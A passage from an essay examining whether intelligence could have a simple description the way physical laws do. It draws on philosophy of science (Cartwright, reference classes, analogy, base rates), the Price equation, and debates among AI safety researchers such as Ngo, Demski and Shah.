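Even so, biologists' models often depend on only a few combinations of their parameters. Transtrum and colleagues describe a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 29 equations and 48 parameters. By repeatedly removing the least important combination, they reduced it to six equations and 12 parameters that fit the same data and make the same predictions. One of the 12 combines seven of the original parameters. Renormalisation would not have helped, because biochemical networks are uneven and lack symmetry.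 However, a model that needs 12 parameters for a single signalling pathway is still much more complicated than a law of motion. Drugs and mutations also act on particular proteins or genes, so someone who wants to control the cell still has to know how those affect the 12 parameters.

### Free constants and ideal conditions

The Standard Model, to which Domingos compares his Master Algorithm, leaves more quantities undetermined than quantum electrodynamics does. Physicists have to measure the masses of the particles, the strengths of the forces and several other quantities because the theory does not predict them. The usual count is 19, or at least 26 if the properties of neutrinos are included. Maxwell notes that physicists generally regard the theory as unsatisfactory for this reason.

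The constants take few bits to write down. Twenty-six numbers with ten digits each, which is more precision than most of the measurements have, take up about 860 bits, or a hundredth of the length of the AlphaZero outline. The complaint about the constants is that they make physics less unified, since nobody can derive their values from anything more basic. The values also matter. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) describes a traditional division in which the mathematical structure of the laws makes them discoverable, while the values of the constants make life possible.

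In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that the simple laws are true. Under the law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance. But charged bodies also exert electric forces, so the force between them is not the one the law gives. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the electron and proton is about 10^39 times stronger than the gravitational attraction. A physicist could make the law true by restricting it to cases where no other force acts, but it would then no longer help to explain what charged bodies do. Cartwright concludes that laws lose explanatory power when they are made true.

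In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, Cartwright gives the more ordinary example of Snell's law, which relates the angles of a light ray before and after it enters a new material. The optics textbook she consulted presents the law without qualification on page 21, but some 500 pages later limits it to materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Most materials don't meet this condition, and many split the ray in two.

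The natural reply is that gravity and electricity each contribute a force and the forces add up, but Cartwright answers that only the total force really occurs. She also thinks mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining causes. Theories of heat flow and diffusion, for instance, have simple laws for each process alone but no general rule for several processes acting together. An engineer she knew estimated that the methods of statistical mechanics could not handle 90 per cent of engineering systems.

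In *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), the philosophers John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith defend the exactness of physics. They argue that the law of gravitation alone entails nothing about how bodies move. To predict motion, a physicist has to add assumptions about which bodies and forces are present, and those assumptions, rather than the law, may be false. For example, Kepler's elliptical orbits follow from exact laws and the false assumption that the universe contains only two bodies. They also insist that the separate forces on a body are real, since bathroom scales measure the pull of gravity on a person standing still even though the total force on that person is close to zero.

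This seems right for fundamental physics, where the addition of forces covers so many cases. But Earman and colleagues also accept that psychologists, biologists and economists have evidently discovered no strict laws. So even on their view, exact and simple laws are a feature of fundamental physics and not of science in general. A simple law of intelligence might be more like Snell's law, in that it would be exact for an ideal kind of learner but only roughly right, or wrong, for the others.

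### Simple laws with hard consequences

Newton's law of gravity has only one constant, and it gives simple orbits for two bodies. For three bodies, there is no practical general formula. A computer can calculate their motion step by step, but in many arrangements a tiny error in the starting positions grows until the forecast is useless.

Fluids are harder still. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid with internal friction. For a fluid of constant density they are

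∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density of the fluid, ν its viscosity relative to its density, and f any outside force. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations could ever break down. In September 2026 an unreleased AI system proved that it can, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports. A fluid that starts at rest, and that a smooth force sets in motion, can develop a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster until the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the work took up to 10,000 AI agents about 88 hours. The equations take one line, and this is only a yes-or-no question about them.

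Roberts explains how such complexity arises in a theory with local interactions. A disturbance in one part of the system spreads to its neighbours, then to theirs, and the effects mix. After a while, no experiment confined to a small region can easily distinguish the result from a truly random state. A simple law of this kind can therefore produce a system that appears to have no simple law.

Complicated systems sometimes have simple descriptions at a larger scale. Turbulence is the standard example of intractable fluid motion, but *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) describes very simple models that accurately predict how it begins in certain flows. These models work because they belong to the same universality class as the real transition, so they don't need to resemble the fluid in detail.

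A prediction needs starting values as well as laws. To calculate the motion of the Sun and eight planets, an astronomer must know the mass, position and velocity of each, which comes to 63 numbers that Newton's law doesn't supply. Wigner stresses how much the law leaves unexplained, such as why there is an Earth or why the Moon's orbit is nearly circular, and says that geologists and astronomers have a hard time with such questions. He also points out that only the accelerations, not the positions or velocities, have a simple mathematical expression.

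Specifying the position and velocity of every molecule in a litre of air takes more than 10^23 numbers. For most purposes, the air's volume, temperature and pressure are enough, because of the same insensitivity to detail. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) takes the predictable expansion of a gas as a sign that the world is compressible, and argues that no learning algorithm could exist in a world that wasn't. If that is right, intelligence requires a simple enough world, but it doesn't follow that intelligence itself is simple.

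Averaging simplifies living things less. Rearranging the molecules in a litre of air leaves its pressure the same, but rearranging the letters in a genome kills the organism. *Computational Platonism* (2025) makes a similar contrast and suggests that the laws of biology may be as complicated as the patterns they produce. The short laws of physics still hold inside a cell, but most of what biologists want to know about a cell depends on its history.

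### Do physicists choose the simple cases?

Wigner's essay is best known for a puzzle about mathematics. Mathematicians invent concepts such as complex numbers largely because they lead to beautiful theorems, and physicists later find that these concepts describe nature with remarkable accuracy. Wigner thought this bordered on the mysterious. He also acknowledged how selective physicists are about what they describe.

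Galileo found that two rocks dropped together from the same height land together. The result does not depend on the weather or on who drops them. Wigner credits experimenters with skill at finding phenomena like this, which depend on only a few conditions that are easy to reproduce. He thinks Galileo's most important step was to restrict himself to fairly heavy bodies, because the pattern would have been much harder to find with feathers and leaves. Wigner adds that physicists make their most spectacular predictions about machines, which they build so that they know everything relevant about them.

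Theorists also select which theories to accept and which phenomena to explain. Wigner quotes Einstein's remark that physicists are willing to accept only beautiful theories. He also recalls that F. Werner, a Princeton student, wondered whether a quite different theory, built on the phenomena that physicists now ignore, might explain just as much. Wigner admits that there is no definite evidence against this possibility.

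The way universities divide subjects has a similar effect. A hydrogen atom belongs to physics, a protein mostly to biochemistry and a thunderstorm to meteorology, although the same laws apply to all three. Physics textbooks would contain many simple theories even if most things in the world had none, because researchers tend to assign the things without simple theories to other subjects.

Choice of subject cannot explain everything, however, because simple theories have often worked far beyond the cases that suggested them. Newton could check his law of gravitation to about 4 per cent, and Wigner reports that it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Werner Heisenberg's original rules for quantum mechanics made sense only for regular, repeating motions, which the two electrons of a helium atom do not have. Yet the theory that grew out of them gave helium's lowest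 energy correctly to one part in ten million. If physicists had merely picked easy cases, they should have expected their theories to fail on harder ones.

Wigner recognized that a false theory can give accurate results. For example, the free-electron theory of metals describes many properties of metals and insulators extremely well, even though it ignores most of the forces on the electrons and physicists know it is false. He also did not assume that the laws of nature would all fit together. In 1960 he thought the laws of heredity and those of physics had nothing in common, and he suspected they might conflict. Molecular biologists have since explained inheritance through the chemistry of DNA. This was a success for unifying the sciences, but it did not produce a short formula for an organism.

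Roberts raises a deeper kind of selection. People are small compared with the universe and can only do experiments in small regions of it. They could not in practice compare a large share of all the particles across vast distances, and some experiments would take longer than any observer could wait. Physicists therefore test theories about local experiments, and Roberts finds it unsurprising that these theories are local. In what he calls the strongest and most speculative version of the idea, observers could not exist without sparsity.

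The ring of magnets helps show how these claims differ. Suppose that all 1,048,555 interactions exist and that an observer can handle only two neighbouring magnets at a time. The pair's behaviour depends on the other 18 magnets, which the observer can't control. The observer would therefore get results that kept changing for no apparent reason, rather than a neat theory with 20 numbers. Roberts makes a similar point about completely general theories, in which a disturbance reaches every part at once, so it hardly makes sense to observe anything. A limited choice of experiments would not make such a world look simple. Only the speculative version, in which such a world contains no observers, would explain why the world we observe is sparse.

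Neither version explains why the laws are the same everywhere. An observer who walked around the ring could measure 20 different strengths as easily as 20 equal ones. Wigner says that physics would be impossible without such invariance, but it seems that physics could still be possible if the laws varied slowly or in a regular way. Local observers discovered that the laws are the same here and in distant galaxies, but they could have found that the laws differ.

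If observers can exist only in a world with sparse fundamental laws, then any observer would find the laws sparse, whether or not minds have a simple description. The sparsity of the laws would then be no evidence about whether minds have one. Anyone who argues from the simplicity of physics to the simplicity of intelligence has to show that intelligence also has the features that make physics simple.

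### What would have to hold of minds

The features that make physical theories simple are definite enough to look for in a brain or an artificial network:

- Locality: each part would have to interact with only a few others, and mainly with its neighbours. In a network, a neighbour could be any part with a direct connection, however far away it is. If the effect of each part depended on the joint state of all the rest, a theory of the system would be as long as a table of everything it does.

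- Symmetry: the same rule would have to apply throughout. A learning program can easily meet this condition, and AlphaZero's uses one formula to adjust all the weights. The trained network doesn't meet it in the same way, because training gives different connections different weights. A symmetry in how a system learns therefore needn't survive in what it has learned.

- Insensitivity to detail: most differences between the parts would have to disappear from the behaviour that the theory describes. There are signs of this in artificial networks, since separately trained ones often arrive at similar internal representations, which *Invariance before structure* (2026) traces to the same dependence on a few combinations of parameters. But much depends on the behaviour in question. How fast a person learns telephone numbers might be insensitive to the details of individual nerve cells. Which numbers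 the person remembers can't be, because a memory has to differ from one person to the next in just the sort of detail that averaging removes.

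## Arguing from a reference class

Finding out whether minds have the features that make physics simple would take a great deal of research. Proponents of the argument from physics try to avoid that work by treating intelligence as the next case in a series and predicting that it will turn out as most of the earlier cases did. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, because it requires no knowledge of how the new case works. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, cite evidence that the outside view improves forecasts in at least some domains, but add that people who take it rarely justify grouping their examples together, beyond saying that the examples look alike. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, put biological evolution, technology and computing into one category and projected a single trend through all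 three.

### Which class to use

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man will live to sixty. He is a miner, a smoker and a marathon runner, and these groups have different death rates. The reference class problem is that even accurate statistics for each group do not show which rate is the right one for him.

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main accounts, including those on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some versions of these accounts escape it, but only by constraining probabilities so little that it becomes unclear why anyone should rely on them. Hájek's remedy is to make every probability conditional. The man has one chance of reaching sixty given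 that he smokes and another given that he runs, but he has no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, since the insurer still has to decide which of these numbers to use.

Intelligence belongs to the class of phenomena that once looked hopelessly varied, but also to the class of things that evolution produced and the class of subjects on which psychologists have proposed many theories without agreeing on one. A high success rate in physics means that a phenomenon is probably simple if physicists study it. Someone could accept this and still doubt that it applies to minds.

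The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the insurer, that might be miners who smoke. The narrowest class for intelligence contains only intelligence, so it provides no statistics, and every wider class includes cases that may be irrelevant. An insurer with a million customers can at least check which groupings predict deaths well. But intelligence is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case.

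Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such arguments by asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this test to a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series and used it to predict when the next revolution would come. Farming and industry could easily have begun at other times, so the pattern seems to depend heavily on accidents. The argument from physics has a similar weakness. If seventeenth-century scholars had worked on cancer, language and the weather instead of falling bodies and planets, the list of celebrated successes would probably be shorter, even though minds would be the same.

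### When a resemblance supports a conclusion

A proponent might reply that intelligence belongs in the same class as the phenomena physics has explained because it resembles them. The argument is then an analogy, and philosophers have studied what separates good analogies from bad ones.

In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that the other planets resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun and receive its light, they turn on their axes, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants too. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) uses this example to explain Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. A horizontal relation is a similarity between two planets, such as the Earth and Mars. A vertical relation is a connection between two features of the same planet, such as an effect of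 its moon on its living things. Reid listed horizontal relations, but his argument depends on vertical ones, because the moons of Mars are a reason to expect life there only if moons have something to do with life.

Some exact resemblances give no support to an argument by analogy. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

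Hesse therefore required that the two things share observable properties, that these properties be causally related to the one inferred, and that the two things have no known essential difference. By this standard, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. Bartha finds her conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and smell. He knew of no causal link between these and the attraction of electricity to metal points, but he reasonably suspected that points would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out.

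Bartha keeps two looser conditions. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. Geometry provides a neat example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? Counting similarities between rectangles and boxes is no help, but a proof of the result for rectangles is. If several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The two sides of a rectangle have a fixed sum, and the area is their product. For a box with sides a, b and c, the fixed sum is

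ab + bc + ca,

which is half the surface area, and the product of these three terms is (abc)², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three terms are equal, which makes the box a cube.

The argument from physics takes a shared feature, looking hopelessly varied, and infers another, having elegant primitives. Nothing in physics connects the two in the required way, since things without a simple law also look varied. Locality and symmetry are clearly connected with simplicity, as Roberts's count of parameters showed, so an analogy based on them would be much better. But a proponent would then have to show that minds have these features, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

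### The fact behind the inference

The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that there are no universal rules for analogies or other inductive reasoning, in which the conclusion goes beyond the premises. In his view, facts about the subject justify each inference. *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* (Norton 2019) gives the example of inferring from past snowy winters that future winters will be snowy too. An inference of this form is good where the climate is stable and bad where it is warming.

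Marie Curie prepared a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride and announced, without qualification, that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride. Other scientists accepted this at once. All her samples were also in Paris, but nobody inferred that all radium chloride is there. Chemists already knew that a substance generally has a characteristic crystal form, but they had no similar knowledge about where it is kept.

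Norton makes the same point about the series 1, 3, 5, 7 in *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of his book. Nobody can continue the series without background facts. If the numbers are the distances a stone falls in successive equal intervals of time, the next is 9. If they are the odd numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves, the next is 11. Gravitation, chemistry and the origin of species also form a series, of subjects with simple underlying descriptions, and it is just as unclear whether intelligence comes next.

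Galileo's observations of the Moon, which *The Material Theory of Induction* also discusses, show how much an inference depends on the background facts. He saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and they grew until they merged with it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, and Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains up to four miles high. Norton thinks the comparison with the Earth was only a convenience, and that a head turning towards a lantern would have worked as well. The inference was good because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on the Moon. Galileo also saw depressions that resemble the Earth's seas, but the Moon has no seas, because low ground fills with water only where there is water.

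Inferring that intelligence has a simple description because physics does would require a fact about minds in particular. One such fact might be that most differences between nerve cells have no effect on how well a person learns. The claim that most varied-looking phenomena have simple explanations is too broad. It is almost as general as the uniformity of nature, which John Stuart Mill hoped would support all induction, and like Mill's principle it has many exceptions. The fact that brains consist of matter that obeys simple laws is also too general, because it is equally true of turbulent water and beetles.

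Scientists could then investigate it as they investigate other analogies. For example, engineers use the Reynolds analogy to estimate how quickly a flowing fluid loses heat to a pipe from how much friction slows the fluid. The analogy is written f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the heat transfer. Engineers test it by measuring both quantities, not by counting similarities between heat and friction. They have found that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

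Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule, but objects that the licensing fact is often what scientists hope to discover, so they cannot use it to judge the analogy beforehand. The objection is fair, and it applies to the argument from physics, since nobody yet knows whether minds resemble physical systems in the relevant ways. An analogy that meets Bartha's own conditions can show that an idea deserves investigation before anyone has established the licensing fact, but it does not show that the idea is probable.

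### Successes without the failures

Even if everyone agreed on the class, they would still need to know how often its members turned out to be simple, and a list of successes does not show that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 phenomena looked hopelessly varied in 1700 and that 25 of them eventually proved simple. Popular histories of science describe 20 of those 25, but only two of the other 75. A reader who counts the cases will find a simple explanation in 20 out of 22, or 91 per cent, although the true rate is 25 per cent. Reading more histories of the same kind would not correct the error.

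It is easy to find cases where a simple explanation fails. The physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to the water from a single pump, but cancer has many causes, including chemicals, radiation, viruses and particular genes. Newton used the rule that we should assign the same causes to the same effects to connect the fall of objects on Earth with the orbit of the Moon. One of his examples of the rule was the light of a kitchen fire and of the Sun, but Norton points out that this was a mistake, because a kitchen fire burns fuel and the Sun runs on nuclear fusion.

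People can also disagree about which cases are successes. Nielsen lists the periodic table among the great successes of simple explanation, but Norton uses the chemical elements to argue that nature is not simple, since alchemists posited three or four and chemists need more than ninety. Einstein's theory of gravity was notoriously difficult in 1919, when the *New York Times* repeated a story that only twelve people in the world could understand it. By the 1970s, a standard textbook called its geometric foundation the simplest of any physical theory and Newton's complicated. The judgment changed because of the choice of mathematical language. Description length does not settle the matter either, because a law of physics is so short that the instructions for translating between languages can be longer than the law itself.

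Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, find similar problems in the debate over whether successful scientific theories are true. Theories survive in mature sciences largely because they succeed, so a sample of accepted theories is biased. Nobody can list all the candidates scientists considered, and it is unclear even how to count them. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, since it changed so much over time and from person to person. Someone counting phenomena would likewise have to decide whether planets, comets and tides are three successes or one.

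A fair sample would have to start from problems, not solutions. Researchers might take an encyclopaedia from 1800, randomly pick 200 phenomena it describes as unexplained, and find out how each was later explained, if it was. Before looking up the outcomes, they would need to decide what counts as one phenomenon and what counts as a simple explanation. They would also have to report the phenomena that are still unexplained. If scientists tend to find simple explanations sooner than complicated ones, leaving these out would make simple explanations look more common than they are.

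The philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann are more hopeful about using success rates. They estimate a new theory's chance of predicting correctly from the share of tested theories in its field that have done so (Nyström 2025, *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*). Florian Boge asks why success should carry over to a new theory just because it concerns the same subject. He compares this to trusting an unknown weather forecaster in ancient Greece because some other forecasters had been fairly successful. Nyström argues that Boge's objections do not defeat the method. But the method counts failures as well as successes, and only within one field. For a theory of intelligence, that record would come from psychology, neuroscience and AI, and using the record of physics instead makes Boge's question harder to answer.

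### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers did all this counting and found that phenomena fall into two classes. In a class that includes gravitation, 90 per cent proved simple, while in the other class only 20 per cent did. These figures are invented. Let w be the chance that intelligence belongs with gravitation. If intelligence belongs to exactly one of the classes and is a typical member of it, then

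P(simple) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

The chance that intelligence is simple is 41 per cent if w is 0.3 and 69 per cent if w is 0.7. It exceeds 50 per cent when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Two people could therefore agree on the entire history of science and still disagree about whether intelligence is probably simple.

More successes in physics would do little to resolve their disagreement. If every phenomenon in the class that includes gravitation had proved simple, the estimate at w = 0.3 would rise only from 41 to 44 per cent. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.35 would have a slightly larger effect, but would require evidence about minds rather than physics.

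Magnus and Callender pose a dilemma for people who argue from a theory's success to its truth. If those people have independent grounds for thinking that many current theories are true, they hardly need the argument. If they don't, they are assuming what they set out to prove. Similarly, someone with good evidence that minds belong in the same class as gravitation already has most of what the argument from physics was meant to establish, and someone without it has only assumed a high value for w. The record of physics would still contribute the 90 per cent, though.

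The same two philosophers use a medical example to show why such starting figures matter. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them is ill. The same reasoning applies to a simple theory of intelligence with promising early results. If few phenomena of this kind are simple, most such theories will be wrong, even if promising results are a fairly reliable sign.

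### Vitalism and the limits of explanation

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from the history of science that people who declare something beyond explanation have an extremely poor record. Their main example is vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never account for living things. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to "a vital principle". Yudkowsky and Soares think the vitalists mistook their own ignorance for a property of life, and that people who call intelligence ineffable are making the same mistake. They add that it would be arrogant to predict that scientists a million years from now will understand intelligence little better than people did in 2025.

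Claims that nobody will ever explain something have a poor record partly because of how they get settled. A successful explanation refutes such a claim, but no amount of failure can confirm it, because someone might still succeed later. Nearly all the settled claims are therefore false. Mathematics is an exception, since mathematicians can prove that certain things are impossible, such as a program that computes the description length of every string. Nobody has a comparable proof about intelligence. The record is thus weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still a good answer to anyone who calls intelligence inexplicable only because it seems mysterious.

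This supports the conclusion that intelligence can be explained, but not yet that it is simple. Biologists explained life without a vital principle, but their explanation involves a great many particular genes, proteins and reactions. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Deep Blue, a chess computer with hand-written code, as an AI system that people fully understand, but a program can be fully understood without being short or having elegant primitives. They also accept that there may be no short and complete description of a large language model, since the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand different places inside it. They compare such details to the embers of a burning log, because people came to understand what fire is even though nobody may ever predict which ember will float off first.

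Nielsen also mentions the vitalists, but only to predict that people who doubt that computers can be intelligent will one day seem like them. He treats the existence of a simple algorithm as a separate question.

Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that bears more directly on simplicity. Fire burns in many places and in much the same way each time, which was a clue that something regular and compact lay behind it. Last week's lottery numbers offer no such clue. They argue that intelligence is more like fire. Bees build hives but cannot build dams, whereas the genes that let people chip stone axes also produced brains that invented nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own mechanism, people would have had to evolve a part of the brain for reactors before they could invent one.

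This argument has a better basis than the one from vitalism because it starts from a fact about minds. It counts strongly against the idea that each task has a separate mechanism. However, a mechanism can be useful in many situations without being simple. Stockfish's old list of chess features worked in positions its programmers had never seen, yet it was long and had no single principle behind it. A few dozen quite different mechanisms might likewise combine to handle both axes and reactors. Estimating w would require knowing how many mechanisms there are and whether they have a common origin.

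### Worth investigating or probably true

Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible": an idea may have a certain probability, or it may only have passed an initial screening and deserve further study. The weak version of the argument from physics needs plausibility only in the second sense, and the examples of Newton and Mendeleev are enough to establish it.

Research practice also gives the weak version some support. Norton recommends trying simple hypotheses first, even if they are no more likely to be true, because they are easier to work with and usually easier to refute. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that the speed at which galaxies recede is proportional to their distance. New data would have exposed an error in that straight line much sooner than in a complicated curve that can be adjusted to fit almost any data. This gives Nielsen a better reason than optimism to look for a simple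 algorithm. But the strategy works only if researchers are willing to give up the simple hypothesis when it fails. Some nineteenth-century physicists spent years searching the light from atoms for patterns like the overtones of a tuning fork, and quantum theory eventually explained that light quite differently.

The strong version gains much less because it needs an actual probability, which in the invented example could be anything from 20 to 90 per cent, depending on w. Evidence about which physical systems minds resemble, and in what respects, could narrow that range a great deal, while adding more successes of physics to the list would barely narrow it.

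## Is intelligence more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness?

Whether minds can be described as simply as gravitation depends on what they resemble. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed two possible comparisons, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a two-kilogram cart rolling at three metres a second hits a stationary one-kilogram cart and sticks to it, the pair rolls on at two metres a second, whatever the carts' shape, colour or age. Fitness is roughly the average number of offspring left by an organism of a given kind. It matters as much to biologists as momentum does to physicists, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits. A thick coat helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on the fox's metabolism, prey and parasites. A formula for an organism's fitness would have to describe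 its whole body, its genes and its environment, so Ngo doesn't think biologists have merely overlooked a simple equation.

Ngo expects intelligence to be more like fitness, mainly because every known example of it is messy, including human and animal brains and the artificial neural networks that come closest to imitating them. Most human reasoning also consists of linking vague concepts and recognising useful patterns, which nobody knows how to write down exactly. Ngo is optimistic about mathematical descriptions in general because of their record, but he thinks intelligence is less likely to have one than that record suggests. The people he disagrees with think it is more likely.

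His examples of messiness are mostly finished minds, which could be complicated even if a simple procedure produced them. Fitness has a simple, one-line definition, but the way an organism's traits affect its number of offspring is complicated. Intelligence may be similar. "The ability to learn about and reach goals in a wide range of situations" is a short definition, but we can't tell from it which arrangements of nerve cells have that ability.

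### Natural selection among four beetles

Nielsen lists natural selection among the great successes of simple explanation, while Ngo uses fitness as his example of something without a simple formula. Both are right, and an equation that George Price published in 1970 helps explain why. Price was a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory late in his career. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it, the change in the average value of a trait z from parents to offspring is

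Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here w is a parent's fitness relative to the average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. Gardner defines selection as the covariance, Cov(w, z), which is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term, the average of w times Δz, covers everything that changes between parent and offspring for other reasons.

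Suppose that four beetles reproduce without mating, and that each young beetle's horn is half a millimetre shorter than its parent's.

| Parent | Horn (mm) | Number of offspring | Offspring's horn (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | none |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 7.5 |

The parents' horns average 5 mm. The beetles leave one offspring each on average, so w is each beetle's number of offspring. The average of w times z is (0 + 4 + 6 + 16)/4 = 6.5, and subtracting 5 gives a covariance of 1.5. The other term is −0.5. The two terms add up to 1, so the average horn should grow by 1 mm, and the four offspring do average 6 mm.

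The sum would have come out right for any numbers in the table, because the equation assumes nothing about beetles, genes or horns. The offspring's average is the average of w(z + Δz) over the parents. Subtracting the parents' average and rearranging gives the equation.

For the same reason, nobody could use it to predict that beetles would have horns at all, or to find out why long horns helped. The table doesn't determine what happens in the next generation either. If a new predator catches beetles by their horns, the covariance will turn negative. A biologist can sometimes run the calculation forward, for instance when there are only two kinds of individual with known fitnesses, because the average then determines the share of each kind. With more kinds, the biologist needs further assumptions, as *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains.

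Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies the Price equation to simulated songs. The simulations ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The average song changed in almost the same way each time, although selection favoured simplicity in the first version, had no effect in the second and favoured complexity in the third. The Price equation can distinguish these cases, but only with data on who learned from whom and what everyone sang.

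Critics have compared Price's equation to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to hear. A general definition of selection has also helped settle a dispute. Biologists argued for decades over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps groups. Theorists used Price's equation to show that the two accounts divide the same covariance in different ways.

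### The same arithmetic for learning

Price's equation also applies to learning, with hypotheses in place of beetles. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and both seem equally likely. The expected chance of heads is then 62.5 per cent. If the coin lands heads once, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of heads under that hypothesis, divided by the expected chance. These factors, which correspond to the beetles' relative numbers of offspring, are 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 for the fair coin and 0.75/0.625 = 1.2 for the biased one. The probabilities therefore become 40 and 60 per cent, and the expected chance of heads rises to 65 per cent. The increase of 2.5 percentage points equals the covariance between the factors and the two chances of heads.

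Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to most of the methods that engineers use to train neural networks. All of them fit the formula

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where θ stands for the weights. The force f is the slope of performance, which gives the direction of improvement. M rescales the step to allow for how sharply that slope changes, b includes any momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the variation available in the population, and f measures how strongly each trait goes with fitness.

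This formula is about as short and general as a formula for learning could be, but Frank describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't settle the question in favour of simplicity. An engineer still has to supply the measure of performance, the layout of the network and the data, and those largely determine whether the result plays chess or translates French. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the Price equation back to a rule for splitting a change in a product into two parts. The same rule underlies both the standard method of calculating how to adjust a network's weights and the method economists use to analyse wage gaps, so it can't contain much information about minds in particular.

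### Did biologists need the theory?

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum. He thought Ngo had even understated the point, since no two organisms live in exactly the same environment and so each faces selection on slightly different criteria. But he denied that this mattered much for research. Biologists still needed the theory of evolution to explain the many similarities among animals, and MIRI was looking for a theory that would do the same for rational agents. Demski also pointed out that biologists have built further theory on fitness, such as the explanation of altruism towards relatives.

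Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one. He thought understanding what makes animals fit would be fascinating but slow to help. Farmers bred better crops and livestock long before Darwin. Shah found antibiotics a more persuasive example, since evolution explains why overuse makes them less effective. He thought doctors would have discovered this anyway, though later and after more deaths.

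Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Shah was thinking of formulas for the fitness of particular organisms, whereas Demski meant the whole theory of evolution. Shah agreed that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, had probably been very influential in medicine.

Shah then restated the issue as whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build further layers of theory on. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that calculate it. Engineers can therefore stack enough layers to build a search engine, which nobody could explain in terms of logic gates alone. Imprecise theories don't stack like this. If each layer holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, ten layers all hold only 35 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent each, they all hold 99.9 per cent of the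 time. Shah guessed that a theory of rationality would be too imprecise, and that several layers would separate MIRI's work from any real AI system. Demski agreed that Shah was asking the right question.

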